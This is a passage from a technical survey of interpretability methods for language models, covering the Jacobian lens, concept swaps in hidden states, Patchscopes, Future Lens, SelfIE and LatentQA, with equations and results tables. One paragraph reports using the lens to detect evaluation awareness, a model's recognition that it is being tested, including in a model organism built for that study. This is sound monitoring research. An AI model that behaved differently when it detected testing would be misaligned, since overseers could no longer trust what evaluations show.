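Each row of $W_U J_\ell$ is the J-lens vector of one token. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) explains that, once the linear part of the final normalization is folded into the unembedding, this averaged vector is exactly the direction in which a small change to the hidden state raises the token's score fastest on average across contexts. If "rugby" ranks high in a reading, the state points in a direction that typically makes the model more likely to output "rugby", now or later in the text, though it may never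 do so on the prompt at hand.

A vocabulary has more tokens than a hidden state has entries, so the J-lens vectors can usually be combined to produce any state. To narrow this, Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of points reachable by adding a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, with non-negative weights. This set is a union of cones rather than a flat subspace. A state's J-space component is the nearest point in the J-space, which a search algorithm approximates. Most of a hidden state lies outside the J-space. In the middle layers, about 25 vectors were active at a typical position, and they explained at most 10% of the states' variance beyond what the same number of random directions explained.

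The readings also depend on depth. In roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, they are mostly noise. From about 38% to 92% of the way through, they are words for concepts related to the text or the task. In the last few layers, they switch to the next token. Gurnee and colleagues call the middle range the workspace. They can't tell whether the early layers hold nothing the model could put into words, or whether the lens fails there because those layers are so far from the output.

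### Intermediate steps instead of answers

Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six sets of prompts that require the model to work out a concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the output. The sets cover two-step factual questions, translation, mental arithmetic, rhymes, typos and associations. They counted a concept as recovered if it ranked among the lens's top tokens at any layer, and combined the results for different cutoffs into one score. The J-lens did best on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two-step questions and associations and substantial on the rest. Even a J-lens averaged over only ten texts beat both other lenses.

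The tuned lens came last. On a question whose answer is the colour of Mars, the J-lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successive depths. The logit lens produced fragments at first, then also gave "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers. The tuned lens gave "red" from layer 38 onwards (layer numbers in this study are percentages of the model's depth). It recovered almost nothing on associations and rhymes. The tuned lens learns to predict the token after the tested position, which in those sets was a full stop or a line break.

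In the first third of the network, the tuned lens's matrix was practically the identity. The tuned lens predicted the output better than the logit lens almost entirely because of its offset, which is the same for every text. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the offset, the two lenses gave nearly the same distributions. The better predictions at these depths were therefore not evidence about what a particular hidden state contains.

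These six sets suit the J-lens because they test for intermediate concepts, not predictions. The tuned lens agrees best with the model's final distribution at every depth, while the J-lens agrees less than even the logit lens through most of the network. Which lens is better depends on whether one wants to know what the model will output or what it computes along the way.

### Swapping one concept for another

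A concept that appears in a reading need not be one that the model works with. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by exchanging concepts inside the hidden states. They take the J-lens vectors of two tokens, $V = [v_s\; v_t]$, and calculate how much of each the state contains, $c = V^\dagger h$, where $V^\dagger$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$. They then swap the two amounts:

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big).$$

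Here $\sigma$ exchanges the two entries of $c$. The component of the state orthogonal to both vectors is unchanged. On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. Swapping "spider" for "ant" in the hidden states at every position changes the model's answer from 8 to 6.

In 50 two-step questions of this kind, the swap brought the matching new answer to the top in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect about 17 percent earlier in the median case than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model still had to derive the answer from the intermediate concepts. If the vector for "spider" contained some of the vector for "8", so that swapping it changed the answer directly, both swaps should have worked at the same depth.

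Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the J-space has any special role, since other directions might encode the same concept just as well. They built concept vectors without the lens, from differences between average hidden states. They then split each vector into its J-space component and the remainder, and repeated the swaps with each part. In one experiment, the model thinks of an item from a category, such as a sport, and names it. A trial succeeds if the swapped-in item reaches the model's top five outputs. In the other, the model answers a two-step question, and a trial succeeds only if the new answer ranks first.

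| What they swapped | Naming an item | Two-step question |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space contents held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The J-space component contained only 6–7% of the vectors' variance in the naming experiment and roughly 10–15% in the two-step one. The last row shows that even the remainder works mostly by causing later layers to write the concept into the J-space. This is good evidence that the model uses these small components for its intermediate steps. The evidence is stronger for the two-step questions than for naming an item. J-lens vectors are defined as directions that make the model say a word, so we would expect some success at changing which word it names.

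The swaps don't always work. When the researchers exchanged one country for another in prompts about capitals, languages and other facts, the answer changed to match in 42 of 48 trials. Swapping number words failed in all 48 trials. Either the model handles small numbers outside the J-space, or it represents them in directions that the vectors for number words don't match. Swaps succeeded more often when the original concept was strongly present in the lens beforehand.

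Other experiments test whether the model uses the concepts that appear in the J-lens. Given a Spanish passage, the lens showed "Spanish" whether the model had to name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, continue the text or say whether the passage switched languages. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the first two answers, the author from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the model still continued the text in Spanish and still detected an inserted French sentence. In another experiment, the model continued text with a fixed line length and broke the lines at about the right place, although no numbers appeared in the lens. When asked for the length of a line, it answered 46 and the numbers did appear. Swapping the forties for the sixties changed its answer to 65. The model may therefore be keeping count even when no numbers appear in the lens.

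### What the average loses

With entries of 0 and 1 for $a$ and $b$, XOR can be written as $f = a + b - 2ab$. The slopes are then

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial a} = 1-2b,\qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial b} = 1-2a,\qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial s}=0.$$

The slope for $s$ is zero on every text, so the J-lens can't pick up the entry that misled the tuned lens. (The residual stream may carry $s$ to the last layer, but $W_U$ gives it no weight.) The slopes for $a$ and $b$ are not zero, but they cancel:

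| $a$ | $b$ | Output | Slope for $a$ | Slope for $b$ | Reading with this state's own slopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 (no) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 (yes) | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 (yes) | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 (no) | −1 | −1 | −2 |

Raising $a$ makes "yes" more likely when $b$ is 0 and less likely when $b$ is 1. If all four states are equally common, both columns of slopes average to zero, so the J-lens returns nothing about the answer, even though the model always computes it correctly.

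That result depends on how the network behaves between the four states. The formula $a + b - 2.5\max(0,\,a+b-1.2)$ gives the same four outputs, but its slope for $a$ is 1 at three of the states and −1.5 at $(1,1)$, which averages 0.375. The same holds for $b$. The J-lens therefore scores "yes" highest at $(1,1)$, where the model's answer is "no". The lens can't read an entry that the model ignores, but it can still incorrectly combine the entries that the model uses.

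Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, relate the average Jacobian to the best linear fit, the matrix that predicts a layer's later states with the smallest squared error. If the hidden states followed a Gaussian distribution, the two would be identical:

$$\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = \mathrm{Cov}(f(h),h)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1}.$$

Yan and colleagues treat departures from this equality as a bias of the J-lens. In the XOR example, where the states are far from Gaussian, the departure is useful. If $s$ is also written as 0 or 1, the best linear fit gives it a slope of 0.8 because $s$ predicts the answer, whereas the average Jacobian gives it a slope of 0. For Qwen3-8B, they report that this bias and the error from approximating a nonlinear function with a linear one both shrink towards the output. They offer this as an explanation for the poor readings in early layers.

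Averaging also dilutes effects that occur rarely. Suppose again that an MLP at layer 20 turns a Colosseum direction $c$ into $r$, the vector for "Rome", with a slope of 1 when the landmark is present and 0 otherwise. If one position in 10,000 involves the Colosseum, the average map sends $c$ to $c + 0.0001\,r$, and the J-lens doesn't return "Rome" at layer 10, but a tuned lens can include the whole lookup. This difference may explain why the J-lens showed intermediate steps where the tuned lens jumped to the result. However, the dilution also hides anything else that later layers extract only in unusual contexts.

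A few large Jacobians can also dominate the average. Yan and colleagues found that a small fraction of position pairs accounts for most of the total squared size of the Jacobians in Qwen3-8B. They rebuilt the lens from only the largest 20% of pairs and counted the layer-position combinations where an intermediate concept ranked in the top ten. The average count over six tasks rose from 18.7 to 22.1, but it fell to 16.5 when they kept only the top 1%. The filter didn't help on two-step questions (16.6 without it, 16.4 with the top 20%), and the researchers describe the work as unfinished.

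Since each J-lens vector belongs to a single token, the lens can show the concept of blackmail only as "black". Gurnee and colleagues therefore also built a "template lens" for about 12,700 words. For each word, they had Claude write passages that lead up to it, averaged the hidden states at the end of these passages, subtracted the average over all words and multiplied by the inverse covariance. The same Gaussian argument suggests this should approximate a J-lens vector. The template lens recovered intermediate concepts of one to four tokens about equally well, while the J-lens did much worse on longer ones. On the XOR states, however, a template for "yes" would rely entirely on $s$, because $a$ and $b$ have the same averages before a "yes" as everywhere else. Gurnee and colleagues did find that the template lens sometimes jumps to the answer too early, as the tuned lens does.

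### One Jacobian per context

The obvious way to keep slopes from cancelling is to compute the Jacobian at each state instead of averaging. For each state, the last column of the XOR table multiplies each entry by its slope at that state and adds the results. Both "yes" states score 1, and the "no" states score 0 and −2, so the Jacobian for the individual state separates answers that the averaged one does not. It also gives $s$ no weight.

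Gurnee and colleagues average over prompts on purpose, however, because a Jacobian from one prompt mixes the model's general tendency to put a concept into words with how the model uses that concept on this prompt. On a prompt that asks for the Colosseum's city, the lookup is active, so the prompt's own Jacobian sends $c$ to $c + r$ and returns "Rome" at layer 10, as a tuned lens might. Some single-prompt Jacobians, computed with parts of the network held fixed, reproduce the model's output exactly. They are useful for tracing which inputs produced an answer, but less useful for finding the layer where the answer appeared. The full matrix also has to be recomputed for every prompt, whereas the J-lens needs only one matrix per layer for all prompts.

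*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) proposes an intermediate method, the J++-lens. It sorts each layer's hidden states into eight clusters, averages the Jacobian within each cluster and combines the eight matrices with positive or negative weights. Clusters that separated $b=0$ from $b=1$ would keep the two slopes for $a$ from cancelling during averaging. But if the weights are the same for every state, the combination is still a single matrix, and no single matrix can decode XOR.

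The derivatives used in the Jacobian lens can also be modified. Gurnee and colleagues tried holding attention patterns fixed, so that a change to a state affects what information attention moves but not how much it takes from each position. This recovered about the same concepts, and the resulting vectors sometimes had a larger effect on the output. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) describes the R-lens, which keeps the values from the model's ordinary run but replaces the local derivatives with factors from relevance propagation, a method for dividing an output among its inputs. This can change which directions stand out, especially in early layers, without adding new vocabulary.

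### Outside checks

Anthropic invited several experts to comment on the study and published their responses alongside it as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) ask how far the J-space resembles the brain mechanism that their theory links to consciousness. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on subjective experience. Dehaene and Naccache exchanged several rounds of comments with one of the study's authors in May and June 2026, while the study was still changing, partly in response to their questions. This exchange probably improved the experiments, but it also means that the commentary is not an independent replication.

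Outsiders can't rerun the experiments on Claude's internal states, but Gurnee and colleagues released code, and the lens works on open models. *JLence*, a reimplementation from the written description, runs on a Mac with four Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Its author checked the derivatives against the effects of small changes to the states and found agreement to within about 1–2%. This confirms that the derivative can be computed as described, but it doesn't show whether a given reading is correct. A Hugging Face article, *J-Space*, reproduces a smaller example.

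*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) compared the J-lens with the logit lens on Minerva-7B, looking for answers that the model seems to hold internally but doesn't give. Between 61% and 94% of the model's depth, the J-lens detected such answers on 25 prompts and the logit lens on 21. The rank of the answer differed in only 14 of 125 cases. On a question about the Mona Lisa, for example, the J-lens already listed competing painters at 16% depth, while the logit lens gave nothing related, but the two were almost indistinguishable from 64% onwards. On this model, the simpler logit lens would therefore have led to much the same conclusions about the later layers. The four extra detections don't prove that the J-lens is more accurate, because there is no independent evidence of which answers the model held internally but didn't give.

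The lens did less well in a test of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Gurnee and colleagues had scored this awareness by how much more probable the lens made "fictional" and "simulation" than a hundred unrelated words. On Opus 4.6, the score agreed fairly well with a trained verbalizer. A randomly chosen position that the verbalizer had flagged outscored an unflagged one 85% of the time. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) applied the same score to a model built to study evaluation awareness, to predict when it would emit a marker. At the start of the model's reply, the median result over four benchmarks was 0.531, where 0.5 is chance. A longer list of words raised the median to 0.717, though one benchmark stayed near chance (0.516). Both scores came from the J-lens at the same position, so the median of 0.531 was due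 at least partly to the choice of the two words.

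## Inserting a hidden state into a second prompt: Patchscopes

The logit, tuned and Jacobian lenses end at the output matrix, so they can only return single tokens, ranked by score. Patchscopes inserts the state into a second prompt, which can be written to elicit a capital city, a description or a summary, so the output can be a whole sentence. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) presented the method as a general framework and tested it on models with 6 to 13 billion parameters.

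### One run and its five settings

*Can Large Language Models Explain Their Internal Mechanisms?* (Hussein, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2024), an interactive introduction from Google, uses Spain as an example. A researcher takes four steps to test whether a model's hidden state for "Spain" yields the country's largest city.

1. Run the inspected model on a source prompt that ends in "Spain", and save that token's hidden state at some layer $\ell$.
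2. Transform the state with a map $f$ if necessary. Within a single model, researchers usually leave it as it is.
3. Run the decoding model on the inspection prompt "The largest city in x", where x is a placeholder, up to a chosen insertion layer $\ell^*$.
4. Overwrite the state of x at that layer with the saved state, let the remaining layers compute as usual, and check whether the generated text contains "Madrid".

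The inserted state stays in place while the model generates, so each new token can draw on it through attention. In symbols, with a bar for states in the second run, the patching step is

$$\bar h_{\ell^*,\,i^*} \leftarrow f(h_{\ell,\,i}).$$

The researcher chooses five settings: the inspection prompt, the position $i^*$ in it, the map $f$, the decoding model and the insertion layer $\ell^*$.

Some choices give back the older methods. If the insertion layer is the last one, only the final normalization and $W_U$ remain. No attention follows, so the rest of the inspection prompt can't affect the result. With an unchanged state this is the logit lens, and with a trained affine map it is the tuned lens. (The Jacobian lens fits too, with $J_\ell$ as the map.) Ghandeharioun and colleagues don't regard this notation as a contribution in itself, but it shows which combinations nobody had tried.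 Their own experiments insert the state earlier:

| Readout | Inspection prompt | Map | Insertion layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | no effect | none | last |
| Tuned lens | no effect | trained, affine | last |
| Token identity | random tokens, each repeated after an arrow | none | same as source layer |
| Attribute extraction | "The largest city in x" | none | every layer in turn |
| Entity description | three names with descriptions, then x | none | same as source layer |
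| Two-step questions | one half of the question | none | every layer in turn |

### Predicting the next token

In the first experiment, Ghandeharioun and colleagues asked how early they could read a model's final prediction. They tested LLaMA2 13B, Vicuna 13B, GPT-J 6B and Pythia 12B on 2,000 text samples each. The inspection prompt repeated a few random tokens in the form "tok → tok" and ended with one more token, whose state they overwrote. They then checked whether the top token after patching matched the top token of the ordinary run.

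In all four models, this Patchscope agreed with the model's own prediction more often than either lens did from layer 10 upwards, with gains of up to 98% between layers 18 and 22. Below layer 10, every method did badly; the Patchscope was about as good as the logit lens, and the trained map was slightly better than both. Changing the exact tokens in the prompt made little difference in LLaMA2, but replacing the repeated examples with padding gave worse results overall.

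The Patchscope does more computation than the lenses. It inserts the state at the layer it came from, so the state still passes through all the remaining layers. The only change is that attention draws on the inspection prompt instead of the source prompt. High agreement at layer 20 therefore means that the last token's state already contains most of the information from the source text needed for the prediction. In the first ten layers, attention is still adding that information, which is also how Ghandeharioun and colleagues explain the poor results there.

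The comparison with the tuned lens has two weaknesses. *Patchscopes* uses regression to fit its version of the lens, a map, to the final hidden state, as *Jump to Conclusions* does, whereas Belrose and colleagues fit theirs to the final distribution. It also uses only 10,000 examples. In Pythia 12B, each entry of the predicted state depends on 5,121 fitted numbers, which leaves fewer than two examples per number, so the map may have overfitted. The experiment shows that the later layers extract more from a state than this map does, but not how much more they would extract than a well-trained tuned lens.

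### Extracting attributes from a name

The second experiment used GPT-J and facts of the form subject, relation, object, such as "United States", "largest city", "New York City". Ghandeharioun and colleagues kept only facts that GPT-J completes correctly when prompted in words. To avoid asking for the object in the source prompt, they used short snippets of Wikipedia text that contained the subject. They took the hidden state of the subject's last token and inserted it into a second prompt, where they did ask for the object. For comparison, they trained a logistic regression probe on each layer. The scores are percentages, averaged over all source layers.

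| Task | Probe | Patchscope |
|---|---|---|
| Colour of a fruit's outside | 35.5 | 71.0 |
| Phase of a substance | 73.8 | 91.9 |
| Currency of a country | 17.7 | 51.0 |
| Country a food comes from | 5.1 | 63.8 |
| CEO of a company | 5.0 | 47.8 |
| Constellation of a star | 17.5 | 18.4 |
| Type of object | 65.6 | 54.8 |

The Patchscope did significantly better on six of twelve tasks, and the probe did significantly better on one, the type of object. The Patchscope's advantage was most consistent in early layers. Almost all the cases where the probe did better were in later layers, where the states have shifted towards predicting the next token.

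Part of the gap comes from the design of the probe. It can only return answers that occur among its training labels, and half of the tasks had fewer than 40 examples. If a company in the test set has a CEO who runs no company in the training set, the probe can't get the answer right, whatever the hidden state contains. Ghandeharioun and colleagues left out tasks on which the probe failed completely, such as capital cities, where it scored 0% and the Patchscope 61.6%. The same problem probably contributes to the probe's low score for CEOs. The comparison is fairer for the phase of a substance, which has only a few possible labels, but the scoring rule helps the Patchscope most on that task.

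### One right answer in 32 attempts

For each hidden state, the probe makes one guess, while the Patchscope makes one for every insertion layer. Ghandeharioun and colleagues counted the Patchscope as correct if any of its generated texts contained the answer within the first 20 tokens.

Take a model with 32 layers and a question with ten equally likely answers. If each insertion layer produced an independent random guess, the chance that at least one of them was right would be

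$$1 - 0.9^{32} \approx 97\%.$$

With GPT-J's 28 layers it would be about 95%. Real outputs are not independent guesses, because the same state goes into the same prompt every time. Chance would be 10% if all 32 runs always gave the same random answer, and 100% if they always covered all ten answers between them. Many outputs also name none of the possible answers. The 97% is therefore not an estimate of the chance level in these experiments or a limit on it, and it doesn't show that a score of 51% on currencies is worthless.

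It does show that the usual chance level of 10% no longer applies, and that a Patchscope's score isn't comparable with that of a probe that makes one prediction. A suitable baseline would insert a state from another country at all the same layers and count how often the right currency still appeared. Another option is to choose the insertion layer in advance, using examples that don't count towards the score.

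Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) used six of the same tasks on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* Patchscopes scored 31% on currencies and 73% on athletes' sports when any insertion layer was allowed and the results were averaged over source layers 1 to 15. The scores were 9% and 22% when the source layer was 15 and the only insertion layer was the first. The drop can't all be attributed to the stricter insertion rule, because the source layers also differ. Li and colleagues list 11% and 16% for source layer 15 in another comparison, so the source layer may explain much of the drop.

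Researchers can also report how many attempts succeed. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) patches states from a model's written reasoning and reports both the share of problems on which at least one patch produces the right answer and the share of all patches that do. The first share alone would not distinguish a problem with one lucky patch from a problem on which nearly every patch worked. In Llama 3.1 8B, successful patches were denser and spread over more layers when the original reasoning had been correct.

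The any-layer rule could affect the results most in Ghandeharioun and colleagues' experiment on two-step questions, such as "The current CEO of the company that created Visual Basic Script". They collected 46 questions for which Vicuna 13B could answer each step separately. They ran the second half of the question alone, took the state of its last token, and inserted it at the end of "The current CEO of". If the state represents Microsoft, the model can continue with "Satya Nadella".

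Patching gave the right answer on 50% of the questions. The model scored 19.57% without help and 35.71% when told to think step by step. No whole number of questions out of 46 gives 35.71%, so that figure probably covers a slightly different set. But patching counted as a success if any combination of source layer and insertion layer worked. With 40 layers, it had 1,600 attempts at each question, while each baseline had one. The researchers also used their knowledge of where each question divides. They call the result a proof of concept, not a rival to step-by-step prompting.

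Most successes came from inserting the state at layers 6 to 16, and insertion worked better on average when the state went into its original layer or an earlier one. This would make sense if the model normally identifies Microsoft only after the layers that could have retrieved its CEO.

### What the second pass can add

Ghandeharioun and colleagues also suggest the inspection prompt "The capital of X is". Suppose a layer-1 state for "France" is put in the place of X. That state is little more than the embedding of the word, so it is unlikely to contain the capital. The model may still answer "Paris", because it has almost all of its layers left to look up the capital, just as it would if "France" had been typed into the prompt.

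Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't guarantee that the state itself stored everything in the answer, because the computation after patching can add information. They claim only that the remaining computation can decode the information from the state.

Even that claim needs care if the insertion layer is lower than the source layer. Suppose a 28-layer model looks up capitals at layer 10, and a state from layer 20 still identifies France but doesn't contain Paris. In the original run, only eight layers remain, and none of them performs the lookup. If the same state is inserted at layer 1, it passes through layer 10 and the model outputs "Paris". The full network can extract the capital from this state, even though the layers after layer 20 can't. Inserting the state at layer 20 avoids running it through the extra layers.

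The insertion layer can therefore help show where the lookup happened. If a state yields "Paris" only when it is inserted near the bottom of the network, the second pass probably found the capital. If it still yields "Paris" when inserted near the top, where the remaining layers can do little, the state probably contained the capital already. The any-layer rule discards this evidence by merging all the insertion layers into one result. In the attribute experiment, late insertion did worse. Ghandeharioun and colleagues attribute this to traces of the placeholder, but we would also expect it if the second pass had been doing the lookups.

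The method does guarantee isolation from the source prompt. In an ordinary run, later layers can keep drawing information from earlier words, but once the state is patched into a separate prompt, they no longer have access to the source prompt's words. If the decoded text contains a detail from the source prompt, either the inserted state carried it or the decoding model inferred it from something else in the state. The guarantee covers information the model gathered from its input, but not facts it learned in training, such as "Paris".

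Later work has found the second problem in practice. *Faithful-Patchscopes* (2026) reports that the decoding model's biases limit how faithful the descriptions are. *The Elephant in the Question* (2026), which has the decoding model respond with an image instead of text, also warns that decoding can favour the model's prior expectations.

### Following a name through the layers

Isolation is most useful for finding out when a token has absorbed the words before it. Ghandeharioun and colleagues ran Vicuna 13B on "Diana, Princess of Wales" and took the state of the last token, which belongs to "Wales". Their inspection prompt described Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung in a few words each and ended with x. They inserted each state at the layer that it came from. Shortened, the descriptions were:

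| Layer | Description |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | a country in the United Kingdom |
| 3 | a country in Europe |
| 4 | a title of female sovereigns or queens consort |
| 5 | a title of the Prince of Wales's wife |
| 6 | Diana (1961–1997), first wife of Prince Charles |

The word "Wales" by itself wouldn't suggest a royal title, so by layer 4 the state must have contained information from the words before it. It is less certain that the state in the last row includes "Diana", because a state that contained only "Princess of Wales" might also lead the model to describe her, the best-known holder of the title. One could test this by running "Catherine, Princess of Wales" and checking whether the description changes.

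Other names showed a similar pattern. In Pythia 12B, the last token of "Alexander the Great" was decoded first as Great Britain, then as the Great Depression, and only at layer 5 as the ancient ruler. Intermediate readings like these would be hard to get from a probe, because its labels would be unlikely to include the Great Depression.

In a larger test, Ghandeharioun and colleagues used the 200 most and 200 least popular entities from a question-answering dataset and measured the word overlap between the descriptions and Wikipedia's. In Vicuna, the overlap rose over the first five layers and then slowly fell, and it was much lower for the least popular entities. Hussein and colleagues inserted the states at the first layer instead and had another language model grade the descriptions. They found that a 40-layer model typically resolves names within its first 20 layers.

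The decoding model can also be larger than the inspected one. When Ghandeharioun and colleagues read states from Vicuna 7B with Vicuna 13B, the descriptions generally improved for both popular and rare names. The two models' states differ in format, so the researchers first trained affine maps between their layers. On next-token prediction, the best combinations of layers matched the model's top token in up to 70% of cases for the Vicuna pair and 80% for a pair of Pythia models. Inserting states into early layers of the larger model worked best.

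The larger model's better description may draw on what that model learned in training, rather than on more information from the state. If only Vicuna 13B has learned a rare person's biography, it can produce that biography from a Vicuna 7B state that encodes just the name. In the Pythia family, though, the larger model was no use as a decoder, because the smaller one gave better descriptions.

### Leftover placeholders and unfamiliar layers

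Ghandeharioun and colleagues found that what they call placeholder contamination can lower overlap after layer 5, even if the states lose no information. For example, Vicuna 13B described "Paris Hilton" as a socialite and television personality at layers 5 and 6. Its description was "Placeholder for a variable or concept" at layer 7 and "x is a placeholder" at layer 10.

This happens because patching replaces the state of x only from the insertion layer upwards, so the layers below still hold the state of the letter x. If x is the last token of the prompt, the first generated token is unaffected, because the model computes it from the patched state and whatever that state attends to above the insertion layer. The next token passes through every layer, and below the insertion layer its attention can pick up the original x, so a later insertion leaves more of x in place.

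Inserting a state at an early layer replaces the placeholder's own state in most layers but creates a different mismatch. If a state from layer 30 is inserted at layer 3, the next layers process a kind of state they never received in training. Barez and colleagues list this as a key limitation, because an inserted state can move the model's activations outside their usual range. Inserting the state at its original layer keeps it in a format the later layers were trained on, but leaves the placeholder's state in every layer below. In either case, the state comes from a different text than the one now surrounding it.

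Hussein and colleagues recommend starting with the same layer for source and insertion, and choosing an earlier insertion layer for open-ended descriptions. They also advise putting the placeholder late in the prompt to reduce contamination. They say that more complicated prompts may require trying many configurations. This brings back the problem of repeated attempts unless researchers test the chosen configuration on new examples.

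A different placeholder may not help much. *Prompt Compression via Activation Aggregation* (2026), which inserts vectors into prompts in a related setup, found little difference between neutral placeholder tokens. Position mattered more, as accuracy fell steadily when the insertion moved away from the placeholder in either direction. The map $f$ can also be adjusted. *Superscopes* (2025) amplifies the state before inserting it, which increases the influence of its direction relative to what the later layers add. The technique also works on the outputs of MLP blocks, which Patchscopes can rarely interpret.

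### Reading several tokens ahead: Future Lens

Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Future Lens*, had already used a second prompt to test whether one hidden state contains information about tokens beyond the next one. After "Madison Square Garden is located in", GPT-J predicts "New", then "York". They tested whether "York" could already be predicted from the hidden state at "in".

Pal and colleagues compared linear maps with two kinds of inspection prompt. The fixed prompts were four generic phrases, such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about". The learned prompts were ten trained vectors instead of words, with a separate set for each layer. They kept the model frozen and adjusted these vectors until the patched run's distribution for the token after next matched the original run's. For both kinds of prompt, they inserted the hidden state at the last position, at the layer it came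 from.

The learned prompts predicted the token after next with over 48% accuracy at the best layer. Pal and colleagues report these results at layer 14 for tokens that begin a lowercase word, which made up 42% of the test positions:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Learned prompt | 51.9% |
| Linear map to the vocabulary | 26.4% |
| Linear map to the final hidden state | 20.8% |
| Fixed prompt | 19.2% |

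A poor result with a fixed prompt is weak evidence that a state lacks information, since a better prompt may reveal it. The learned prompt, however, might supply the answer itself. It is the same for all texts, so it can't store "York" for this one, but it can make the frozen layers perform a task that ordinary text would never make them perform.

The prompts have another advantage over the linear maps. According to Pal and colleagues' formulas, the patched run receives the tokens in between, so it already has "New" when it predicts "York". A table of the token that most often follows each token reached 20.1% on the same task, so the preceding token alone can't account for the learned prompt's accuracy, and most of the rest must come from the hidden state.

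But the state could be supplying only the identity of the current token. A table that used the last two tokens, "in" and "New", would be a stricter baseline, but the study doesn't include one. However, the learned prompt's accuracy peaks in the middle layers, while the current token should be easiest to recover near the bottom. This suggests that the state also contributes some wider context. As with France and Paris, the question is whether the state contains "York" or only enough context for the later layers to work it out.

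Accuracy also rose with the probability the model assigned to its next token, from 26% when that probability was below 30% to 95% when it was above 90%. The test used only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, so the overall figures may be higher than on ordinary text.

### Asking for a summary: SelfIE

*SelfIE* (Chen, Vondrick and Mao, 2024) introduced a similar method at the same time as Patchscopes. It uses a chat model's ability to summarize a message, but replaces the message with a hidden state. The prompt contains five placeholders in the user's turn, followed by the beginning of a reply that introduces a summary of the message. SelfIE inserts the same state at all five placeholders, normally at layer 3 of the 80-layer LLaMA-2-70B-Chat.

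Once the model has begun a description, it may continue from its own words. If it generates "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", the state may have contained the whole statement or only the mountain. Chen and colleagues therefore score each generated token $t_i$ by how much the inserted state $h$ raises its probability, given the inspection prompt $I$ and the tokens generated so far:

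$$\mathrm{relevancy}(t_i) = P(t_i \mid I, t_{<i}, h) - P(t_i \mid I, t_{<i}).$$

If "attraction" is nearly certain after "Mount Everest is a popular tourist" with or without the state, its score is close to zero whether or not the state contained the idea. A high score shows that the token depends on the state, but not that the state contained it. In the France example, the state might raise the probability of "Paris" from 1% to 90%, a relevancy of 0.89, even if the second pass looked up the capital.

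Chen and colleagues tested the method on stories generated with TextWorld, a platform for text-based games. They took the hidden state from an object's last mention and asked the model to choose between two descriptions of the object's condition at the end of the story. The model chose correctly 60% to 80% of the time, and did better with states from later layers. Its accuracy matched that of a linear probe trained on 100 examples. The results are less impressive than the percentages suggest, because guessing would be right about half the time, but they show that the method recovers some of the information without any training.

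In this test too, accuracy depended on the insertion layer and was generally higher below layer 20 than at later layers. Chen and colleagues suggest that a state inserted too late may not have enough layers left to reach the token that produces the answer. They expected early insertion to work because all layers write to the same residual stream, which might give their states a shared format. The results partly fit that idea, but Belrose and colleagues' transfer penalties show that formats change with depth.

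Chen and colleagues also used the descriptions to decide how to edit the model. In one experiment, the prompt told the model to treat humans as more important than aliens, and the model did so in all 100 test scenarios. They then changed the weights of layer 6 so that a chosen input state would produce an output state whose description was about equality. Afterwards, the model put humans first in 2% of the scenarios and treated both equally in 96%. When they made the same kind of edit with randomly chosen states, it still put humans first in 95%. The descriptions evidently helped them find an edit that worked. But the output state might have had this effect even if the input state's description was wrong, so the experiment doesn't confirm both descriptions.

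Some failures occur because the decoding model doesn't follow its instructions. In the TextWorld test, the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2-Chat gave an answer other than the two options 27.17% of the time, compared with 17.68% for the 13-billion version and 3.84% for the largest. Once Chen and colleagues discarded these answers, all three models were about equally accurate. The smaller models' states were apparently just as readable, but the models were worse at choosing one of the two options as instructed. Training can address this weakness, either by changing the decoding model's weights or, as in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (2026), by fitting only the map $f$ while the model stays frozen.

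## Training a language model to describe hidden states

Patchscopes and SelfIE leave the decoding model unchanged. One can instead train it on hidden states paired with text, so it learns to handle inserted states and answer questions about them in full sentences. But training introduces labels and new weights that don't come from the inspected model.

### Asking questions about a whole layer

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2026), in *LatentQA*, train a decoding model to answer open-ended questions about hidden states. They call the method Latent Interpretation Tuning, and its first version dates from Pan and colleagues' preprint of December 2024. It works as follows:

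1. Put an instruction, such as "Imagine you are a pirate", in front of an ordinary question, such as "What color is the sky?"
2. Run the inspected model on this text and save the layer-15 states of all the tokens in a chosen part of it.
3. Have another model, OpenAI's o1-preview, write questions and answers about the instruction, for example "How will the assistant speak?" and "Like a pirate".
4. Insert the saved states at the first layer of a copy of the inspected model, add the question, and train the copy to give the answer.

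If $H$ stands for the saved states, $q$ for the question and $a_t$ for the tokens of the answer, the loss is

$$\min_\theta\; -\sum_t \log P_\theta(a_t \mid H, q, a_{<t}).$$

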